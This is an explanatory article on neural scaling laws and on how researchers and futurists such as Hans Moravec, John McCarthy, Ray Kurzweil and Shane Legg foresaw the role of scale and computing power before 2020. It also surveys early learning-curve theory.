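# Early recognition of neural scaling laws by outside observers before 2020, and what their forecasts got right

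## What a scaling law says, and who is meant by outside observers

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a neural network's error falls as the network grows or is trained with more data or computing power. Neural networks are the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence, including chatbots. Scaling laws became famous in 2020, when researchers at the AI company OpenAI published them for language models. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), other researchers had found power laws in both model size and data shortly before OpenAI's team named the phenomenon. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the goal of predicting large training runs from small ones back to 1993. Before 2020, a few people outside OpenAI measured how error changed with scale, forecast machine intelligence from the price of computing,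 or argued in essays that scale mattered more than new ideas. Scaling laws predict less than people often suppose, and this affects how much these observers can be said to have foreseen.

### Training, loss and the power law

A network contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. The parameters start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this step, often billions of times.

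Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. The loss is one bit if that probability was a half and three bits if it was an eighth. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) writes that random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A model that has learned little more than the frequencies of letters and spaces reaches about 5, sentences start to make sense at around 2, and people doing the same task reach about 0.7. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of training, because a large network can memorise its training examples.

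Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The network runs on every example, so compute grows with the product of parameters and data, and doubling both quadruples it. Lourie and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, converted from the figure that Branwen gives. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

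The simplest scaling law lets only the data vary:

error = a × D^(−b) + c

Here D is the amount of training data, and a plot of error against D is called a learning curve. The constant a sets the curve's overall height, the exponent b determines how steeply error falls, and c is the irreducible error, which remains however much data one adds. The term a × D^(−b) is a power law, which means that multiplying D by a fixed factor always shrinks the term by the same proportion, whatever the starting value of D.

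If c is zero, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−b), and halving the error requires 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| Exponent b | Cut in error from twice the data | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 4 times as much |
| 0.35 | 22% | 55% | about 7 times as much |
| 0.07 | about 5% | 15% | about 20,000 times as much |

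The bottom row describes a case that occurs in practice. Most earlier theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a study from the Chinese company Baidu, reported measured values between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.07, a team that trained on 10 million words would need 200 billion to halve its error.

Papers on scaling laws show straight lines because they plot the data and the error on logarithmic axes. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula, again with c at zero, gives log(error) = log(a) − b × log(D), which is the equation of a line with slope −b. On a log-log plot, each step to the right multiplies the data by ten and each step down divides the error by a fixed factor, so a power law comes out straight. On ordinary axes, the same numbers drop sharply at the left and then look almost flat, so a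 reader could easily conclude that the method had stopped improving. With b at 0.07, however, every tenfold increase in data removes 15% of the remaining error, whether the increase is from one million examples to ten million or from one billion to ten billion.

A nonzero c bends the line. Suppose the error is 30%, of which 10 points are irreducible, and b is 0.5. Four times the data halves the other 20 points, so the total error falls to 20%. Sixteen times the original data brings it to 15%, and no amount brings it below 10%. The irreducible error can come from randomness in what the model has to predict or from mistakes in the data, such as wrong labels. With very few examples, a model does no better than guessing, and the power law starts only once the model has enough data to learn from.

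The most widely used scaling formula today has a power-law term for parameters, another for data, and a constant. If only the data grows, the parameter term stays the same and soon accounts for most of the remaining reducible loss. Dario Amodei, who worked on OpenAI's scaling papers and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, compared model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. If you add more of only one, he said, the reaction stops when the others run out.

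Although they are called laws, nobody has derived these curves from an accepted theory. Asked why scaling works, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that "we still don't know" and called it almost entirely an empirical fact. Anyone who extends the curve is therefore assuming that whatever produced it will continue. The curve can also be hard to find. Lourie and colleagues trained small language models, of 4 to 34 million parameters, and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a scaling law. It showed clearly at 64 and became accurate only at 256. Their models are modern, so applying the result to the networks of the 1990s involves some guesswork, but it suggests how competent people could work with small networks for years and miss the pattern.

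### A curve, a belief and a date

People conflate three claims about scaling. The narrowest is that loss falls predictably as data, parameters or compute grow. A much broader claim, the scaling hypothesis, is that simple networks will become generally intelligent if they are large enough and train on enough data. The third is a forecast that machines will be able to do a particular thing by a particular year.

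Even experts mix these claims. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that what his group noticed in 2019 and 2020 is "called kind of scaling laws, or the scaling hypothesis today", as if these were two names for one thing. Branwen's essay contains all three claims: OpenAI's measured curves, the hypothesis, and the dates that the roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn decades earlier from the falling price of computers. But it states the hypothesis carefully. The strong form holds that once someone finds an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks is enough to produce sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. A weaker form, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, holds that general intelligence needs several separate algorithms, which researchers must still invent one by one, though each will improve with scale.

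A measured curve does not establish the hypothesis, strong or weak, without a further argument, and Branwen supplies the best-known one. Once a model has learned the easy patterns in text, the cases that remain require knowledge of the world, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. A model that predicted text as well as a person would have to handle all of these, and it would be odd to deny that it understood them. The argument holds only if the curve continues all the way down to human level, and Branwen lists ways in which it might not. There might not be enough text in the world, or the network might use its capacity to memorize surface facts, or it might level off because its design was wrong.

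Another problem is that loss is an average over everything the model predicts, so the cases that matter most can have almost no effect on it. Branwen estimated that a model that always got "he" and "she" right would beat one that picked between them at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Amodei raised the same worry about programming when he spoke to Patel, saying that the few pieces of text on which good code depends might get lost among all the others, though he thought this unlikely. The hypothesis may well be true, but a smooth curve for speech recognition or translation could not have shown it.

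Amodei said that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures while specific abilities are "very hard to predict", and compared this to the difference between forecasting the climate and forecasting one day's weather. In his example, a model's accuracy at addition can jump suddenly even though the probability it gives to the right answer has been climbing for a long time, from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is too low to show up in a test score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend. Some of that irregularity probably comes from how people run the tests, since one question-answering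 task behaved erratically in one group's experiments and followed a smooth curve in another's.

Loss and ability are still related. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". But someone can know how much lower a future model's loss will be without knowing what the model will be able to do, as Branwen found in 2020. Using OpenAI's formula, he calculated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24. He asked which abilities that would bring and answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did.

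Predicting a date requires still more, because a learning curve plots error against data or compute, not time. With the same exponent of 0.07, halving the error takes a little over fourteen doublings of the data. That would take about fourteen years if the supply doubled every year, or about seven if it doubled every six months. The pace depends on chip prices, budgets and willingness to take risks, none of which the curve measures. Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that he holds the same hypothesis as in 2017, and separately gave a 90% chance that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. In the same conversation, Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that laboratories now add after text prediction. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same steady gains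 there. How much that proves is open to dispute, but the belief in scale had gone beyond the curves that outsiders could check.

### Outside observers, and what earns a forecast credit

An outside observer is someone who was working outside OpenAI when they made the measurement, forecast or argument in question. This includes researchers at other companies and universities, futurists, and people who wrote independently.

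The line between outsiders and insiders is not always clear. The Baidu researchers were outsiders only in the sense that they worked for a different company; they were professionals with access to a large firm's computers. Amodei is harder to place. He joined Baidu's speech recognition group in late 2014, made the networks bigger, gave them more data, and saw them improve each time. He told the investment firm a16z that he then spent a year at Google Brain, Google's research group, before becoming one of OpenAI's first employees, so what he noticed at Baidu was an outside observation. But he has also said, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days", and at first he thought the pattern might be specific to speech recognition. By his account, he set out his general view in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, when he was already an insider at OpenAI.

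Successful forecasts are easy to find in hindsight, so cases like this need a fairly strict standard. A forecast deserves credit if the forecaster wrote it down at the time, attached a date to it, made it specific enough to fail, and turned out to be right for the reason given. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) shows why each condition matters in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. He studied old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. He observed that people arguing for or against the feasibility of long-range forecasting tend to list a few predictions that support their view, either ones that look prescient in hindsight or ones that failed badly. Any list of people who "saw scaling coming" has the same problem unless it includes their failed predictions.

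Forecasts were often too vague to check. Anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But it is unclear what would fulfil a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, since a program might do well only on IQ tests, or beat people only at chess. Branwen asks sceptics of scaling which specific task and which specific number would change their minds, and whether they had predicted anything like GPT-3 in writing. Believers in scaling should answer the same questions. Branwen admits that he had long been highly sceptical himself, and that he had expected the curves to start bending before models reached GPT-3's size.

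Being right for the reason given is the hardest condition to check. Someone might have written in 1990 that computers would translate well by 2020 because linguists would by then have finished writing down the rules of grammar. The date would be good, but the forecast would not be evidence of insight into scaling. Muehlhauser found very few studies that showed what had made a forecast accurate. He also found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so readers can't tell a lucky guess from a firm conviction, and that studies seldom had a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show whether a forecast had been difficult to make. Measured curves are easier to judge on most of these counts, because whoever publishes one specifies the quantity, the slope and the range, and the next, larger experiment shows whether the results still fit the curve.

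## Forecasts from computing power, 1976 to 2011

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecast dates Branwen cited in 2020, worked on robot vision in the 1970s as a graduate student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that the laboratory's computer took seconds to go through every point of one camera image, minutes to find a few extended patterns in it, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more in a tenth of a second. He concluded that artificial intelligence needed about a million times more computing power, and that cheaper electronics would eventually provide it.

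The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg later made forecasts that also started from the growth of computing. None of the three had measured a learning curve. Their graphs showed how much computing a dollar or a machine provided each year, so they needed a separate argument to connect computing power to intelligence.

### A factor of a million

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the brain with the PDP-10, the computer that he and many other AI researchers used. He began with vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each glimpse as a picture of a million points, and the eye takes in about ten pictures a second. He judged the visual cortex thick enough to hold a thousand layers, each applying one simple operation, such as detecting edges, to the whole picture. On this estimate, the brain performs 10,000 whole-picture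 operations a second. A PDP-10 running tightly hand-written code would need 160 seconds for one, making the brain 1.6 million times faster. Moravec cut this to about 100,000, because a programmer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

Moravec also tried a cruder comparison, which counted how fast the brain could change state and ignored what it was computing. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch every thousandth of a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. A similar count for the PDP-10 gave at most 10 million. He called the ratio "about a million". His own figures put it nearer four million, but the difference hardly matters with assumptions this rough.

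Moravec based his dates on the price of electronics. A transistor cost $100 in the early 1950s, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, and he estimated that prices generally fell tenfold every five years. He expected the new microprocessors to speed this up, cutting prices a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. After this thousandfold fall, the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million, which would put what he called "human equivalence" within reach in about 1986.

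This date was for hardware. Moravec designed a network to connect the processors and sketched how programming languages might use them, but admitted that the software outlines were "only partly baked". He thought that programs would come faster once researchers had enough computing power to experiment. He argued that they were putting their effort into finding efficient methods that might not exist, when a faster machine would let them test inefficient ones against each other and improve the best. He compared this to flight, where a powerful enough engine can make even a shingle fly and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. In 1978 the science fiction magazine *Analog* bought a version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, in which Moravec suggested that human equivalence itself might come by the next decade.

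### The quarrel with McCarthy

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and the founder of the Stanford laboratory, soon disagreed. Moravec's essay is dated 12 May 1976, and McCarthy's file of notes on it is dated 29 May. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

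McCarthy's strongest objection used Moravec's own arithmetic. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called this "simply false". If it were true of vision, a slow computer would still give the right answer but take longer. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days, and a newer PDP-10 model, the KL-10, would cut that to about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to show a machine fully processing a single picture.

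That is a good objection to the claim that researchers already knew what to run. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's other claim, that slow machines delayed the search for something to run, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture cannot test many ideas.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec wrote that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. He also recalled that colleagues found his own estimate "horribly pessimistic", since it implied that they were a million times further from the goal than they had supposed. In a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, he allowed that the view that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

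Moravec ended the 1976 essay with a section titled "Bombast", where he accused the field of snobbery. He wrote that its leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and disdained the suggestion that AI's problems were mostly ones of scale and complexity. This is recognisably a belief in scale, though Moravec was not yet talking about networks that learn from data.

### From the retina to the whole brain

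By the end of the 1970s Moravec could see that nobody was going to fund an Apollo programme for AI, and by the mid-1980s even a single supercomputer for the purpose seemed unlikely. He decided to redo his estimate more carefully for a book, *Mind Children* (1988). This time he started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function fairly well and robot vision programs did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation using MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

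1. The retina sends a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so it needs 100 million instructions for a million of them.
3. The retina repeats this about ten times a second. Matching it therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
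4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

In 1988 Moravec used the same figure of a billion operations per second for the retina but got only 10 trillion for the brain. According to his 2004 account, he scaled up by the number of neurons in 1988 and by volume in 1998, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1988 figure implies that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but the counts in his 1998 paper, 100 billion and 100 million, give a ratio of only 1,000. The same retina figure can therefore give estimates for the brain from 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations per second, depending on the scaling used.

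Moravec checked the 1998 figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the only basis for that fraction is the estimate itself, so the check is close to circular.

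The researcher Anders Sandberg raised a better challenge in the peer commentary on the 1998 paper. He objected that the retina is unusually stereotyped and highly optimised, and made his own estimate from the connections in the cortex. He assumed 100 million clusters of neurons with 100 trillion links between them, each carrying about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computational equivalent for one. He thought the error could run in either direction, since the retina might do more computation for its size than the rest of the brain, or less because it has to be thin and transparent. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something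 better emerges".

If a forecast extrapolates exponential growth in computing power, a hundredfold error in its estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date by only a decade or so. A hundredfold is fewer than seven doublings, which take about seven years if computers double in power every year and about thirteen if they double every two.

### What the dates were dates for

For the 1998 paper, Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Power had doubled about every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s. People in the semiconductor industry were predicting an end to this growth, but Moravec replied that engineers had published similar warnings in the mid-1970s, after which progress sped up. He wrote that if the pace held, home computers would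 reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The date at which computers would reach 100 million MIPS depends on how fast computing power doubles. In 1999, Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* mentioned a new $1,600 Apple laptop that could do more than 500 MIPS. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would end in about 2017 at one doubling a year, 2025 at one every 18 months, and 2034 at one every two years.

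The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to surpass the brain's computing power within a decade. He based his forecast on a cheap machine because he didn't think anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were millions of real people to hire. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. David Villa, another commentator, suggested that spending more would be worthwhile, because a machine slightly beyond human level could design better and cheaper ones. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that hardly anyone saw enough need for AI, or enough chance of success, to pay for it.

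People have since argued about what Moravec predicted, and his texts do contain several different forecasts:

| Text | What would exist | On what machine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Hardware equal to a brain | $1 million worth of processors | about 1986 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Hardware for 10 trillion operations per second | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Hardware for 10 trillion operations per second | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
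| Moravec, 1998 paper | Hardware for 100 trillion instructions per second | Home computer | before 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 preface | Humanlike competence | $1,000 computer | about 2038 |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robot brains that start to rival human intelligence | Computer doing 100 trillion instructions per second | by 2050 |

In the 1998 preface and again in 2004, Moravec recalled his 1988 forecast as being about $10,000 computers, but the book itself gives $1,000 by 2030, as does a reader's review at Street Tech. So between 1988 and 1998, his estimate of the computing needed rose tenfold, but his date for a cheap machine hardly moved, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed.

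He usually gave a later date for intelligence itself than for the hardware. He expected four generations of robots at ten-year intervals, starting in about 2010, with roughly the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He told the journalist Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. But he did not always separate the two dates. In the 1998 commentary he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", and his toy model there assumed that full AI would arrive in the same year that a researcher's ordinary computer reached 100 million MIPS. He attached no probabilities to these dates, though he remarked in the 1998 preface that his time scale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

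### Thirty years at one MIPS

Anyone who forecast human-level machines within a few decades had to explain why the previous few decades had produced so little. Moravec argued that AI researchers had spent thirty years using computers of about the same speed. He wrote in 1998 that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

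Hans Moravec traced the computing power available to AI researchers from the 1960s to 1998. In the 1960s, laboratories spent a few million dollars on computers that provided a good fraction of a MIPS. The PDP-10s of the 1970s provided just under 1 MIPS. In the 1980s many groups bought a Vax for $100,000, and later in the decade individual researchers got their own workstations for about $10,000, still with about 1 MIPS. By 1990 the same power cost $1,000. The field had used falling prices to buy more computers for more people, rather than more powerful ones. Once prices could drop no further, power per researcher began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years programs learned to read print and recognise speech, and robots started driving across the country.

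Moravec compared this with chess. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the period because chess brought them so much publicity, and the programs kept improving, from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that a machine could examine. This is as close as he came to a scaling curve, because it connects a measured ability to an amount of computing. But he fitted no formula to it, and Deep Blue got its strength mainly by searching through moves, with little learning from data.

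Moravec did notice that faster computers let programs learn more. Programs that read printed text on 10-MIPS machines relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones of 1998 learned everything that way. He expected learning of all kinds to matter more as computers grew more powerful. He described large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would process large training sets and distil the results into programs for many small machines to copy. Companies now do something similar when they train a model once and run it many times. However, in his reply to Sandberg, Moravec wrote that methods more specialised than neural networks seemed much superior for robots.

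The economist Robin Hanson challenged the historical claim. If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? He also suspected that Moravec had picked examples that suited his argument. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Progress that tracked computing power in the first group would then not show that it did so in the second.

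Moravec used the toy model to answer the question about firing people. The model starts with 1,000 researchers who each have a 100-MIPS machine, and the cost of computing halves every year. If everyone stays employed, AI arrives in year 20. Firing half of them and spending the savings on computers brings it forward to year 19, and keeping only ten brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec thought the plan would fail because ten people could not do enough trial and error. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked the important part, how many trials AI would take and how that number depended on people and machines.

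Moravec had less to say about the selection of examples. He said that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to build intelligence from the conscious surface of thought, when most thought was unconscious and required enormous amounts of computing and knowledge. Hanson asked whether the knowledge would then grow as fast as the hardware improved. Moravec conceded that a sudden increase in computing would expose other bottlenecks, but maintained that computing was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time. A learning curve for a single task, with the method held fixed, would have helped here, but Moravec had only the history of whole fields, in which faster machines, better methods and more data arrived together.

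### How people received the books

McCarthy was one of the first readers of *Mind Children*. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) advised Harvard University Press to publish the book because many readers would find its ideas interesting, but he thought Moravec should be franker about the wishful thinking in some of them. His notes call the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". So ten years after their first exchange, McCarthy accepted the extrapolations but found them too familiar to be worth much space. He and Moravec had only ever disagreed about what the extra power would do.

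Public critics mostly attacked Moravec's enthusiasm for robots that would replace humanity. Platt reported that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum compared the danger of *Mind Children* to that of *Mein Kampf*, the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay about Moravec's ideas, and the reviewer Poovan Murugesan complained of "irresponsible optimism". The novelist Vernor Vinge praised Moravec for outdoing all the other technological optimists. None of these remarks concerned whether the retina is a good basis for estimating the brain's computing power or whether computing prices would keep falling.

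Moravec wrote in 1998 that many AI researchers with long careers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and thought a few more centuries more believable. His estimate of the computing required had seemed too pessimistic in the 1970s because it was so large, but now seemed too optimistic because computers were on course to reach it. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, reminded him in the commentary that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines with huge numbers of logical inferences per second and "not much came out of it". Duch thought speed was necessary but that machines also needed the right structure. Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most of the field believed, noting that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a human's, yet nobody expects a mouse to achieve human intelligence.

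The 1998 paper was received more warmly outside the field. It appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, advertised to a mailing list. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

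### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. This gives 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure from the year before. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020, and machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He thought much of the software would come from scanning the brain and copying its design. He also held that the growth rate of computing power was increasing, so even a much larger estimate for the brain would delay the date only slightly. He set successive chapters in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and gave no probabilities for his dates.

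Shane Legg did give probabilities. In 2009 he was working alongside neuroscientists at University College London, and he co-founded DeepMind soon afterwards. He reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year, and that year's review, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg 2009), began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. He expected them to reach about 10^18 arithmetic operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Unlike Moravec, he concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He thought more computing power would help them search and let them use less efficient algorithms.

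Legg's date therefore depended on a judgement about research. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, but would be little help with the cortex for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill the cortex's role, and named deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, among the candidates. For a decade he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. When he tried to quantify this prediction in 2009, the most likely year was still 2025, the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

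In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman questioned Legg's narrow range of dates. Shulman argued that other people with similar knowledge would give very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. He named the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AI and the growth of computing together, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased.

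In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. The middle of his forecast was still 2028, but the late end of his range had moved from 2036 to 2050. On 31 December that year, he still wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of later dates) with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, as before.

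Legg also made a nearer-term forecast, an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. By a proto-AGI, or early form of artificial general intelligence, he meant one system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. It would have to learn essentially all of these abilities, with almost nothing programmed in advance. He did not estimate how much data or computing that would take.

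## Learning curves measured before Baidu's study, 1989 to mid-2017

While Moravec and Legg extrapolated the price of computing, other researchers studied how much data a machine needs to learn a task, working out learning curves first in mathematical theory and then in experiments. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) traces similar curves back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on memory in 1885, and to the engineer T. Wright, who noticed in 1936 that each doubling of a factory's total output of aircraft cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Wright's power law described practice at a repeated job, whereas *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) points out that machine learning is mainly concerned with performance on new examples.

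### Why theorists expected exponents of one half or one

In the late 1980s, theorists mostly proved bounds, guarantees that the error will not exceed some figure. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, gives the argument for the simplest one. The argument concerns a machine that chooses from F possible rules, one of which is correct, and discards any rule that gets a training example wrong.

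1. A rule with error rate ε gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε, so it survives D examples with probability (1 − ε)^D, which is at most e^(−εD).
2. The chance that any rule with an error rate above ε survives is therefore at most F × e^(−εD).
3. Setting this chance to a small value δ and solving for ε gives ε = ln(F/δ)/D.

A network with 100 connections, each of which can only be +1 or −1, has 2^100 possible settings. With 99% confidence, any setting that fits 1,000 examples has an error below about 7.4%, and any that fits 10,000 has an error below about 0.74%. Ten times the data lowers this limit to a tenth, so the exponent is 1.

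The exponent drops to 0.5 if none of the rules is perfect or if some of the training answers are wrong. A single mistake then no longer eliminates a rule, so the machine has to compare how often each rule errs. Estimates of these error rates improve only with the square root of the sample size. Someone who flips a fair coin 100 times will typically misjudge its chance of heads by about five percentage points, and needs 10,000 flips to reduce that to half a point.

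Bounds like these hold for any source of examples, so they describe the worst case. Physicists and mathematicians wanted to know the typical case, and borrowed methods from statistical mechanics, which predicts how a gas behaves by averaging over enormous numbers of molecules. They averaged over all the settings that a network's parameters might have. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found that the curve's shape for large amounts of data depends on whether the training answers contain errors, or noise, and on what kind of machine is learning:

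| Training answers | Machine | Error after D examples | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Only one setting of the parameters is right | a × D^(−1) | 2 times as much |
| Always correct | A whole range of settings is right | a × D^(−2) | about 1.4 times as much |
| Noisy | Always gives the same answer to the same input | a × D^(−0.5) | 4 times as much |
| Noisy | Answers partly at random | c + a × D^(−1) | 2 times as much, for the part above c |

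They used the annealed approximation, which replaces an average that is hard to calculate with an easier one. Viering and Loog describe a simple case where theorists can also work out the exact answer, in which the machine has to find a straight line that separates two groups of points. The exact error is 2/(3D) and the approximation gives 1/D, so the approximation has the right exponent but a constant that is 50% too large.

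Amari also proved, in *A universal theorem on learning curves*, that without noise one measure of prediction error approaches the number of adjustable parameters divided by the number of examples, whatever the network's architecture. Under this formula, doubling the parameters doubles the error for the same data, whereas in modern scaling laws more parameters lower the loss. The results don't conflict, because Amari assumed a network that could already represent the correct rule and so didn't need extra parameters. But anyone who took the theory as practical advice would have had little reason to build bigger networks.

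Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, reached a similar view of networks whose weights and responses vary smoothly. The error of these networks eventually follows an inverse power law, and the number of examples needed to cut it by a given amount generally grows in proportion to the number of weights. Networks whose weights or responses vary in steps can behave differently, and some jump suddenly from poor to perfect performance. Haussler and colleagues added that physicists had also found power laws with exponents other than 1 and 0.5. They also pointed to experiments in which networks with far more weights than training examples learned to read handwriting, although the standard bounds guarantee nothing in that case.

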